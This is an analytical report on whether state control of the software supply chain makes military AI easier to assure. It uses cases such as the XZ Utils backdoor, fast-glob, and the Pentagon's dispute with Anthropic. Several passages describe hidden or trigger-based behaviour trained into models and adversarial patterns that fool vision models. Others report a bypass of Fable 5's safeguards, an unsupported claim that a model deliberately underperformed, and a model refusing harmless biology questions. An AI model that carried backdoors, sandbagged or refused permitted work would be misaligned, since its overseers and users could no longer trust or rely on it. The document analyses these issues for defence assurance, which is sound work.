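# Does State Control of the Software Supply Chain Make Military AI Easier to Assure?

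## What assurance means and what a state can control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, steer drones and sort intelligence. They buy or download most of the software, and the firms that sell it have taken much of it from elsewhere. A software supply chain is all the code, tools, people, services and update channels through which a piece of software is made and delivered. Before a defence ministry fields an AI system, it needs good reason to believe that the system works and that nobody has tampered with it. People disagree about whether state control of the supply chain would make this easier to establish.

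The vision system of a small attack drone is an example of the software a state might try to control. A library of ready-made code, often OpenCV, prepares the camera's images by correcting for the lens, resizing them and tracking moving patches from frame to frame. A machine-learning framework such as PyTorch then runs a trained model on the images, and the model draws a box around an object and labels it "tank". Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* uses much the same example and adds that the frameworks rely on hundreds of other components written by people all over the world. Engineers call the components a product depends on "upstream" and the product itself "downstream".

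No single country owns this chain. A non-profit foundation runs OpenCV, which by its own account has more than 2,500 algorithms and over 40 million downloads a month. According to an old OpenCV list of contributors, an employee of the American company Intel started the project at a laboratory in Nizhny Novgorod, Russia. Another OpenCV list includes an institute in Shenzhen, China, among the supporters of the core programming team. This history is ordinary for a popular library and does not suggest that the code is unsafe. The model also depends on the images and labels used to train it, and often on an older model from which it was adapted. Much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on open-source software such as the object detector YOLOv8, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025).

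*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that together could take an AI system from raw data to daily use. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing those upstream led to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A drone carries only a fraction of that code, but the people who trained its model may have used much of the rest.

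Suppose a ministry must decide whether to send this drone to the front. Would it know more about the drone if the state owned the manufacturer, hosted the library and could order everyone in the chain to open their files?

### Assurance, security, control and sovereignty

NIST, the US standards agency, defines assurance in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved." For a military system the claim, broadly, is that it does what it should and nothing harmful. Somebody has to break that down into statements that can turn out true or false under stated conditions, such as "In daylight, below 300 metres, the drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank in fewer than one case in a thousand," rather than "The drone is reliable."

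Evidence for such a claim might come from test flights, from reading the code, or from records of how the model was trained. An argument must also connect the evidence to the claim. If the test flights took place over a dry range in summer, someone must explain why the results should hold over snow. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that for AI agents this argument is the weakest part, because an agent in the field may no longer match the one the testers saw. They also distinguish the decision to field a system from testing, which produces data, and evaluation, which judges the data against criteria. Whoever makes that decision weighs the evaluation against military need, cost and time, so a state at war may knowingly field a poorly assured system.

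A briefing from NDIA, the US National Defense Industrial Association, lists three possible outcomes of an attempt at assurance: the evidence supports the claim, the evidence refutes it, or there is too little evidence to conclude anything. The last outcome is easy to mistake for success. "We found no backdoor" (a backdoor is hidden access or behaviour that someone planted on purpose) means little unless the search would probably have found one. How much an audit, an examination against stated criteria, can show therefore depends on those criteria and on how much of the system it examines. NIST likewise states that proof of compliance with a set of requirements does not by itself show that a system is adequately secure.

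Three other properties often stand in for assurance in policy debates.

Security here means having few flaws that an attacker could exploit. These flaws are called vulnerabilities, and programmers usually leave them by accident. Security is separate from assurance, since software can be secure without anyone having grounds to believe it, and an examiner can be fully assured that a product is insecure. Security still matters to almost every other claim about software. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, gives the example of a self-driving system whose makers have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on updates can change the threshold at which the car recognises an object, and the safety claim no longer holds. The paper is mainly about language. Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and "assurance"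 has no settled Chinese translation. A promise of "secure" software in translated Chinese policy may therefore mean any of several things.

A state can have a great deal of control, meaning power over its suppliers, but little sovereignty, meaning freedom from foreign dependence. Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian strike drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects its own targets. Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that its computer is a Chinese product built around a module from the American company Nvidia. Moscow could command every programmer on the project and still lose its supply of computers. A Russian-made module would solve that problem, but it would not be evidence that the drone can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

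Germany shows that a state can have control without assurance. The defence ministry owns BWI, the company that buys and runs most of the administrative software of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. Yet *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces* (Paulus, 2025) found that the Bundeswehr has no full overview of the software it uses and mostly does not know which components its products contain. This gap exists because several agencies buy software separately, suppliers rarely hand over lists of components, and nobody has overall responsibility. Owning BWI has not closed it, and without an inventory the ministry cannot make a well-founded claim about its software as a whole.

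### Four risks and three routes

Paulus, a researcher at the German think tank SWP, drew on more than 65 interviews to sort the dangers of the software supply chain into four kinds.

In a third-party attack, an outsider breaks into one link of the chain to reach somebody further down. Russian intelligence did this when it hid malicious code in updates from the American company SolarWinds. In an insider attack, the attacker already belongs to the chain, and may be a disloyal employee, a firm that has come under a hostile government's control, or a subcontractor's engineer whom a foreign state can pressure. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool present in most versions of the Linux operating system, counts as an insider attack, though its author joined the project from outside and took three years to become a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes.

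A supplier's mistake can disable systems without any enemy involvement. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million devices. Lack of maintenance can cause harm without any single event, because known flaws accumulate and some equipment stops being useful when nobody supplies updates. Ukraine's F-16 fighters carry a radar jammer whose software needs updating as Russian radar frequencies change, and only the US Air Force can currently provide the updates. When Washington suspended military aid in March 2025, the updates also stopped briefly. OpenCV, the drone's library, asked its users for donations to develop version 5 because non-profit funding had become scarce. Version 5 did come out, according to heise online's *OpenCV 5.0 brings LLMs to the Computer Vision Library*, but an army that relied on the library had no say in whether the money would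 arrive.

Trouble from any of these sources can travel downstream by three routes, in Paulus's account:

- **The product itself.** Someone alters it before installation or through an update. On the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its military intelligence service used the update channel of the satellite company Viasat to wipe customers' modems. For the drone, the equivalent is a bad update from the manufacturer.
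- **A component.** Someone alters a part that the product contains. The attacker never has to enter the manufacturer's systems, so this route is harder to detect. A small package on which OpenCV depends would do.
- **A service provider's access.** Someone misuses the access that a contractor holds. Hackers linked to Chinese intelligence reached the largest American military shipbuilder through its cloud provider. A firm that retrains the drone's model remotely would hold comparable access. Some experts do not count this as a supply-chain problem, since the software may stay unchanged, but the countermeasures are largely the same.

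### What "central control" consists of

Central control here means a state's powers to choose suppliers, compel disclosure, inspect code and direct fixes across a software ecosystem. Each power applies to a different part of the drone.

| Power | What it could add to the evidence | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Owning suppliers | Access to a manufacturer's staff, records and test results | At components that the manufacturer took from elsewhere |
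| Approving products | A record that one version met stated criteria | At the next update, which may call for a new assessment |
| Hosting code | A log of who changed what, and a copy that no foreign company can withdraw | At flaws that came in with the copied code |
| Compelling reports of flaws | Early knowledge of vulnerabilities that others have found | At flaws that nobody has found, and before any repair |
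| Inspecting source | A chance to look for flaws and planted code, and to see how carefully the developers worked | At the examiners' time and skill, and at the trained model |
| Ordering fixes | A deadline, and someone to hold responsible | At maintainers outside the state's jurisdiction |

States hold very different combinations of these powers. Germany owns a supplier, but its military procurement rules do not provide for excluding an untrustworthy supplier whose product meets every formal requirement. Buyers sometimes rewrite the requirements so that the unwanted firm fails them, which Paulus considers a legal grey area. The United States bars equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE but does not own their competitors. China has a programme to replace foreign technology, Xinchuang, and legally requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours. A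 ministry therefore needs to know which power would produce which piece of evidence, because asking whether "control" helps is too coarse.

Inspection is the power closest to assurance. A friendly team of attackers with access to the source code can check a product for known vulnerabilities, judge the maturity of its open-source parts and see whether the developers followed secure practices. Without the code, it can still find weak configurations. The power to order fixes depends most on circumstances, because problems often originate far upstream, with a small firm or a volunteer whom neither the army nor its direct supplier can command.

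### What outsiders can see

Anyone, not just a state, may read and use the source code of open-source software, and nearly all modern products contain some of it. An open ecosystem is one in which many independent parties write, inspect and supply software, much of it open source. Open-weight models only partly resemble open-source software. Anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), but the training data and code may remain secret. Programmers can also work out what source code does by reading it, whereas Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can infer a model's behaviour from inspecting its parameters alone.

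A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a product. If a flaw turns up in OpenCV, an army with good SBOMs can look up which of its drones contain the affected version. Paulus notes that many current SBOMs are of poor quality. Even a perfect SBOM would have listed the backdoored version of XZ Utils as a normal component.

Provenance is the record of who made a component, from what, and how it reached the user. It can raise questions that a list of parts does not. The widely used code library easyjson drew scrutiny in 2025 because engineers at the Russian technology company VK developed it. According to Just Security, nobody identified malicious functions in it. Users could learn from its provenance whom they were relying on, but not whether the code was sound. For AI models the record is often thinner. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready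 to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, took an imaginary AI programme through the planning stages of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found that the core rules gave little or no direction on governing training data and tracing a model's origins, and that supplementary guidance filled only some of the gaps.

A reproducible build lets anyone turn the same source code into exactly the same program. If an independent laboratory compiles the published code and gets a file identical to the manufacturer's, then nobody inserted anything between the source and the product. The method cannot detect malicious code in the source itself. It also fails for trained models, because training again on the same data does not normally produce an identical model.

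### Three positions, and what would count as an advantage

Supporters of central control hold that a state will gather better evidence about its military AI if it can choose suppliers, demand records and order repairs than if it can only request these things. Supporters of openness hold that many independent examiners who answer to no common authority will find faults sooner than any ministry. A third view is that neither structure determines the quality of the evidence, which depends on skilled people, good records and tests that suit the system. Either arrangement may have or lack these.

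Just Security calls complete government control of the software supply chain neither feasible nor advantageous. For a drone that uses OpenCV, it is hard to dispute that complete control is infeasible. Partial control would still give an assurance advantage if it did at least one of the following.

State control might lead examiners to find planted code more often. This effect is the hardest to measure because undiscovered backdoors leave no record and armed forces seldom publish what they find. A closed system may have few known incidents because it was rarely attacked or because few people looked for planted code.

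State control might get flaws fixed sooner. The time that matters is from when someone learns of a flaw until the repair is running on the equipment. The last part of that period may be long for a military user, because armies that test updates before installing them delay the repair.

Assurance might also produce claims that someone other than the maker can check. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues for outside examiners on the ground that they reduce conflicts of interest and so make the result more credible. But when a ministry owns the company that built the drone, its inspectors answer to the same minister as the maker, even though they may see every file.

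## The case that central control helps

Supporters of central control object that an army relying on the open ecosystem has to trust strangers. The Chinese government calls its alternative *anquan kekong*, usually translated as "secure and controllable". China's National Security Law of 2015 makes this an aim for core network technology, critical infrastructure and important information systems. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, said suppliers should not take a customer's data, manipulate a customer's equipment over the network, or exploit a customer's dependence by blocking a switch to rivals or ending reasonable security support. Ni Guangnan, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for Chinese chips and operating systems, describes domestic control as necessary for security but not sufficient.

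Some American officials have similar worries. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department not to buy hardware or software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence". On 17 December Senator Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the National Cyber Director that open-source development "assumes that contributors are benevolent" and that state-sponsored programmers had started to exploit this. According to the security news site Breached Company (2025), he asked for a federal capability to track the origins of open-source code and for monitoring of contributions from developers in adversary nations. His proposals fall far short of state ownership. An article in Just Security also supports more scrutiny, but only of the most critical systems.

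Between them, these advocates make five arguments.

### Knowing who wrote the code

Code can look harmless and still contain a backdoor. Automated security tools missed the one in XZ Utils, and an engineer found it only after noticing that a computer was using too much processing power. Supporters of control conclude that examiners should look at people as well as code, including who can approve changes, who employs them, and which government could put pressure on them. A state can investigate this better than an ordinary buyer because it has counterintelligence officers.

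Just Security proposes a review led by the office buying the system, with help from the contractor's security staff. Reviewers would compare the software bill of materials (SBOM) with the history of the code repository and with records from the build pipeline, the automated process that tests, compiles and distributes the software. They would then check the names they found against sanctions lists and company registers. Military investigators would join reviews of the most sensitive systems.

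The main example is easyjson, a library for the Go programming language that engineers at the Russian company VK developed. An account owned by VK published it on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the US Treasury had sanctioned VK's chief executive in 2022. According to Just Security, build records and an automated check of contributors could plausibly have flagged the library for closer review. Software can thus depend on a component whose owner many Western buyers would avoid, and ordinary scans will not reveal this because they look for bad code. Nobody found malicious code in easyjson, and the case does not show that VK or the Russian state tampered with anything. A provenance review would have given an army a reason to read the library's code closely, but would not have replaced that reading.

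One objection is that provenance checks work best against people who don't hide their identity. The XZ attacker used the name "Jia Tan", and a reviewer checking that name would have found a volunteer with nearly three years of useful work.

### Orders instead of requests

Suppliers may prefer not to share information about their products that buyers need. Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armed forces, tells investors that flaws in open-source components may expose its systems to attack. According to Just Security, disclosures like this typically leave out whether key maintainers live under a foreign government's jurisdiction. No American statute requires a software bill of materials (SBOM) to cover contributors' origins, and a recent executive order made SBOMs optional.

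A state that can compel disclosure can demand build records, ask who approved a change and set a deadline for a repair without relying on goodwill. China, for example, requires vulnerabilities to be reported within 48 hours.

But suppliers can disclose only what they know, and many have never traced their own indirect dependencies. Government orders also don't apply abroad, so the United States cannot require a volunteer in Moscow to fix anything.

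### One inventory

At least 30 software packages used by the US Defense Department contain fast-glob, a small utility that finds files by patterns in their names. It is also in Iron Bank, the department's repository of vetted software. More than 5,000 public projects use fast-glob, and programmers download it about 70 million times a week.

If someone tampered with fast-glob, one official with a complete central inventory could look up every affected system. Without that inventory, each programme office would have to search its own products, and some would not know they needed to. John Scott, an executive at Rivada Select Services, told a trade publication that the government does not know enough about the open-source software it has to assess the risk. He added that patches arrive weekly with little vetting beyond a check for known vulnerabilities.

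The most practical argument for central control is probably that a body with authority over every supplier can insist on a complete software inventory. The more complete an inventory is, the more useful it is. Germany is a counterexample, because its defence ministry owns BWI but still lacks a full inventory. A complete inventory would also show anyone who stole it which small component would give access to the most systems.

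### Suppliers under an adversary's law

Denis Malinochkin, the only maintainer of fast-glob, lives in Russia and works for the technology company Yandex. He has run the project for more than seven years, and there is no evidence that he has done anything wrong. He says nobody has ever asked him to manipulate it. Researchers at the security company Hunted Labs nevertheless warned that he "could be susceptible to coercion" by Russian security services.

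The argument for exclusion holds even if Malinochkin is acting in good faith, as long as a government has the means to coerce him. Cotton's letter extends this reasoning to companies. Alibaba and Huawei are among the 20 largest contributors in one worldwide index of open-source work, and Chinese law obliges companies to give the state technical assistance. Beijing reasons similarly about American products, which is partly why Xinchuang has lists of approved domestic products.

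Malinochkin replies that fast-glob's source code is fully open and that any user can audit it. Excluding him would not remove his code from the 30 packages, and a new maintainer would start out knowing less about it. Exclusion also would not prevent break-ins at trusted suppliers, such as the one at SolarWinds, an American company.

### Freedom from the vendor

A company that sells software to an army usually decides what the next version will do, what customers may use it for and whether to keep selling it. Supporters of state control argue that an army cannot rely on a system under these conditions, however well it performed in tests. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used this argument against an American supplier.

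The supplier was Anthropic, whose large language model Claude was the first frontier AI model on classified US government networks, as Vincent recounts in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision…* (2026). The department had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 it told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention.

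On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

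Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the department's case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company wanted "an operational veto" and could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The department, he argued, would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. One of its fellows said a company embedded in military systems cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

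Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. It denied having any backdoor or "kill switch". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the disputed operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

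Two courts have reached opposite results, largely because the two laws involved define supply-chain risk differently. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk under that law (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She ruled that openly insisting on contract terms does not meet the law's definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

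The other law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that the law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" requires deception because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

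Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials filed a brief in support a week later. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse predicted that the court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

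The designation has led the department to remove Anthropic's products, though not within the 180-day limit it had set, which ran out in early September. By October it had stopped using them, and Maven, its system for analysing intelligence, had to move to other models, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The removal took longer than planned because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

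### Terms of use and the integrity of the model

Michael's memorandum conflated two questions that need different evidence: who decides what Claude may be used for, and whether anyone can verify that Claude has not been tampered with.

Anthropic's restrictions on military use existed only in a contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see the department's prompts. A state can resolve a disagreement like this by negotiating, choosing another supplier or building its own model. The department chose other suppliers, and its control over suppliers gave it the terms it wanted. It expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

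On integrity, however, the government did not rebut evidence that a Claude model does not change once the department has installed it, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely. Cloud providers and the department test each version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. In court the government moved away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Judge Lin noted that nothing in the department's record explained why its own tests would miss this.

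The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If so, replacing Claude with a competitor's model gave the department better terms but no better evidence about hidden behaviour. It may have lost some assurance for a time, because it had less experience with the replacements in the same systems.

However, training can build terms of use into a model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The appeals court made the related point that Anthropic can reshape Claude's behaviour through training with every release, and that the department cannot keep using old models "trapped in amber". An army can keep a version it has tested, but that version will become outdated, and the army will then have to trust a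 new one.

This is the most persuasive version of the vendor argument, but it applies to every vendor. A model from a state laboratory would need the same tests after each update. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough for the designation. That may be a legal ground for excluding a supplier, but it is not a finding about the supplier's software.

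The dispute supports the claim that armies can become dependent on a vendor, since removing one company's products took about seven months. But the customer ended the supply, and the dispute includes no instance of Anthropic altering or withdrawing a model that the department was using.

### State-owned controls around replaceable models

A state could also leave the models to companies and own the software that surrounds them. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose this in response to the Anthropic dispute. By "decision sovereignty" they mean that the state keeps control of six things:

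- which model outputs may inform which military actions
- how tasks are divided among models
- when a model version changes, and when to return to an old one
- when the system must refuse a request or refer it to a more senior person
- the logs and other records needed for review
- final approval of any action

A supplier can influence military decisions without any formal authority by building restrictions into the model, changing the model's behaviour in an update or threatening to withdraw it. Operators may be unable to find out why the model suppressed an answer. Over time, they may come to expect only what the dominant model will do.

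In the proposed design, a request first passes through state-owned software that records where the data came from. One or more commercial models then produce summaries or options in a common format. The state's software checks these against its own rules, switches to another model if one is unavailable and sends the result to a person. No model output can trigger an attack directly. A log records the model, its version, the prompt and any human intervention. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers test whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

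A defence ministry could adopt this proposal far more easily than it could take over its model suppliers, and the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude suggests why it might want to. But the proposal is conceptual: Wei and Shu report no experiment, and they do not disclose how the "Energetic Paradigm", the proprietary scheme on which they based the design, works.

Replacing models also makes assurance harder. Two models may give answers in the same format and still make different mistakes, so each substitution makes some earlier test results irrelevant. The state's log would record what a model answered, but not whether somebody had trained it to answer differently on a secret signal. The state-owned layer would also be software, with its own upstream components.

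## The case that openness helps

Supporters of openness also accept that an army has to trust code written by strangers, and they argue that other strangers should be able to check it. No ministry employs enough programmers to read the hundreds of millions of lines of code that Cesarano and Monperrus found upstream of AI projects. Universities, rival companies and volunteers already read some of it, and they don't need a contract or a security clearance to do so.

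On this view, anyone should be able to inspect a program's source and rebuild the program from it to check whether the result matches the version supplied. Users should be able to keep repairing software that its maker has abandoned. An army that buys from rival suppliers should lose only part of its capability when one of them fails. Critics should be able to publish what they find without anyone's permission.

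The dispute over fast-glob, a file-finding utility whose only maintainer lives in Russia, began when an outside company, Hunted Labs, publicised who maintained it. The US Defense Department had already approved the package. Nextgov/FCW covered the story in *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025). A vendor of closed software could have kept the same fact confidential.

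### Code, weights and vendors

"Open" can describe source code that is public, a model whose weights (trained parameters) can be downloaded, or a market with several competing vendors. An army can have any one of these without the others. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a model open if its weights are widely available. It adds that some developers also publish their training data and code.

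| | Public source code | Downloadable weights | Competing vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | PyTorch | Meta's Llama | ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Can outsiders see how it works? | Yes, by reading it | Only to a limited extent | Not if the products are closed |
| Can a user keep running it if the supplier withdraws? | Yes | Yes, on the user's own computers | Usually only by switching to a rival |
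| Can a user change it? | Yes | Yes, through further training | Only as far as the vendor allows |
| Does a fault in one product spare the others? | Not if they share the code | Not if they build on the same model | Usually, unless they share components |

Public code can even reduce variety. Fast-glob is free and works well, so thousands of projects use it, and a flaw in it could affect competing products at the same time.

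### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers, including that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and an army can change a key quickly. Engineers have since extended Kerckhoffs's principle to security in general, holding that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows its design. If a system meets this standard, its makers lose little by publishing the design and gain reviewers.

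The principle suits drones because armies lose them over enemy territory. Ukrainian intelligence took apart the Russian V2U, and Russia can do the same with Ukrainian drones. A ministry should therefore assume that the enemy will eventually have the model, whether or not anyone publishes it.

But a vision model has no equivalent of a key. An enemy who has the weights can try thousands of paint patterns on a computer until one stops the model from recognising a tank. Patt, in *AI Competition With China Should Be Done the American Way*, notes that alterations people cannot see have caused self-driving cars to misread road signs. Retraining a model takes far longer than changing a key, and the new version may have a similar weakness. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore hard for military AI to meet. Publishing a model that does not meet it will not make the model secure, although it may help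 friendly researchers find the weakness before an enemy does.

### Many eyes, and who is looking

The best-known argument for openness comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Thousands of people use a popular program in different ways, so they run into different faults. If many of them can also read the code, each fault will probably be "shallow" in Raymond's sense, because its cause will be obvious to at least one of them. Raymond had seen this happen with Linux, whose developers released unfinished versions often and let users report and repair the problems.

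The claim depends on competent people looking for flaws. Suppose each careful reader has a 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of fifty readers finds it is then 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Seventy million downloads by people who never open the file would not raise that chance. Independence matters too. If all fifty readers rely on the same automated scanner and it misses the flaw, they will probably all miss it.

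Raymond was also describing ordinary bugs, which annoy users and so attract attention. Someone who plants a backdoor tries to avoid visible symptoms. The XZ Utils backdoor was discovered because it slowed a computer down, and a better-written one might have gone unnoticed.

Josh Bressers, of the software-analysis company Anchore, responded to the coverage of fast-glob by counting maintainers. His post on Open Source Security (2025) uses a public catalogue of 11.8 million open-source projects. About 7 million have a single maintainer, and the catalogue has no figure for another 4 million. Many of these projects have hardly any users, so Bressers also looked at npm, the main repository for JavaScript code. About 13,000 npm packages had more than a million downloads in a month, and about half of those had one maintainer. Across npm, about 900,000 people maintain more than 4 million single-maintainer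 packages, an average of over four each.

Open-source code can have more readers than maintainers. The engineer who found the XZ backdoor, for example, was not one of the project's maintainers. But a sole maintainer has no colleague with a duty to check each change, and outsiders may assume that someone else is checking.

Bressers concludes that overwork is the real danger and that a maintainer's country is "irrelevant". He argues that Russian intelligence would use a false identity like "Jia Tan" rather than a package that openly belongs to a man in Russia. The figures support his point about overwork, but they don't show that nationality is irrelevant, because a government can still coerce a maintainer who is open about his identity.

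Similar doubts apply to abandoned software. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) cites a Sonatype report that up to 15% of the open-source components companies depend on have nobody ready to repair them. Sonatype sells security products for open-source software, so it benefits from concern about this. An army with the source code could pay its own programmers to take over such a component, which it usually cannot do with a closed product. But it would still need to have the programmers and notice that the maintainer has gone.

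### The defence case for open models

Masao Dahlgren wrote the CSIS brief after two roundtables with officials, companies and researchers in the summer of 2024. The brief applies the argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to specific tasks. Dahlgren sees four possible benefits for the Pentagon.

One benefit of openness is supplier diversity. Training a large model costs so much that the industry tends to consolidate around a few firms. With open weights, a smaller firm can adapt an existing model and compete for defence work.

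Open weights would also help with sustainment, the military term for keeping equipment working after purchase. A model needs retuning as conditions change, and only someone with the weights can do this thoroughly. Dahlgren compares weights to the technical data that mechanics need to service an aircraft. When the US Army chose its next assault aircraft, it rejected a bid $3.6 billion below the winner's because the bidder had not fully met the Army's requirements for a modular design. The winner gave the Army full access to the technical data. Dahlgren expects that developers of closed models are unlikely to hand their weights to a rival for maintenance.

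His third benefit is cybersecurity. The Pentagon can run an open model on its own isolated computers, and many outsiders can test the same model for weaknesses. He suggests that the department might therefore not need to certify the developer. Isolation keeps military data from leaking to the developer, but it doesn't protect against harmful behaviour that the developer trained into the model. Skipping the check on the developer would therefore save time but weaken assurance.

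The fourth is that anyone can retrain an open model for a narrow military task, which allows innovation in specialised uses that large vendors neglect. Dahlgren's example is software that searches documents by meaning rather than exact words. Open models led most performance rankings for the type of model this software needs.

CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and recommends that the Pentagon compare open and closed models directly. The brief does not measure whether examiners find more faults in open models. It received funding from the Omidyar Network, the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation, and from general donors to the CSIS Missile Defense Project.

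Two retired generals have argued more forcefully for openness. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) objects that the Pentagon rents closed systems whose training and testing are controlled by private companies. He wants open models that the United States and its closest allies can "control, audit, and deploy", and suggests that the government might lead their development. His proposal combines openness with central control, so supporters of one do not always oppose the other.

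James Marks, who once commanded the US Army's intelligence school, published a similar article, *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, on 23 July 2026. Marks (2026) writes that no commander would accept a weapon or a communications network with a single point of failure. The provider of a closed model can change it, rewrite the terms of use or restrict access overnight. An army can run an open-weight model on its own computers, audit it, adapt it and maintain it whatever the developer does next.

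Marks's main example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which reportedly refused harmless questions about biology, including basic ones about mitochondria. Anthropic acknowledges that, at least in cybersecurity, it set its filters to block many requests that were probably safe. Marks also repeats an accusation that the model gave deliberately worse answers about AI development, but he offers no test results. Both complaints concern a product for the general public, and an army might negotiate different filters. His claim about auditing is weaker than his claim about control, because an auditor can learn much less from open weights than from source code.

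Fortune, which published the article, describes Marks as a former general and CNN analyst. He is also head of geopolitical strategy at Academy Securities, an investment bank, and founder of an advisory firm for corporate leaders, according to the Milken Institute's *James "Spider" Marks*. Neither firm develops open-weight models.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories that came out the day after Marks's article, argues that transparency can be more secure than obscurity and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The commercial interests are plainer here. Nvidia sells the chips on which customers run downloaded models, and Meta and Mistral, which also signed, have published such models.

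### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

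The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

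An allied army that had built a planning tool on Fable 5 would have lost the model on a Friday evening, through no fault of its own or the tool's. With downloaded weights, it could have kept using the model. This supports Marks's warning about sudden loss of access, although a government made the decision and the company objected. A second American vendor might not have helped much. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

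Central access also made repair easier. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and installed it for all users at once. Nobody can do that for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. The Nvidia letter concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

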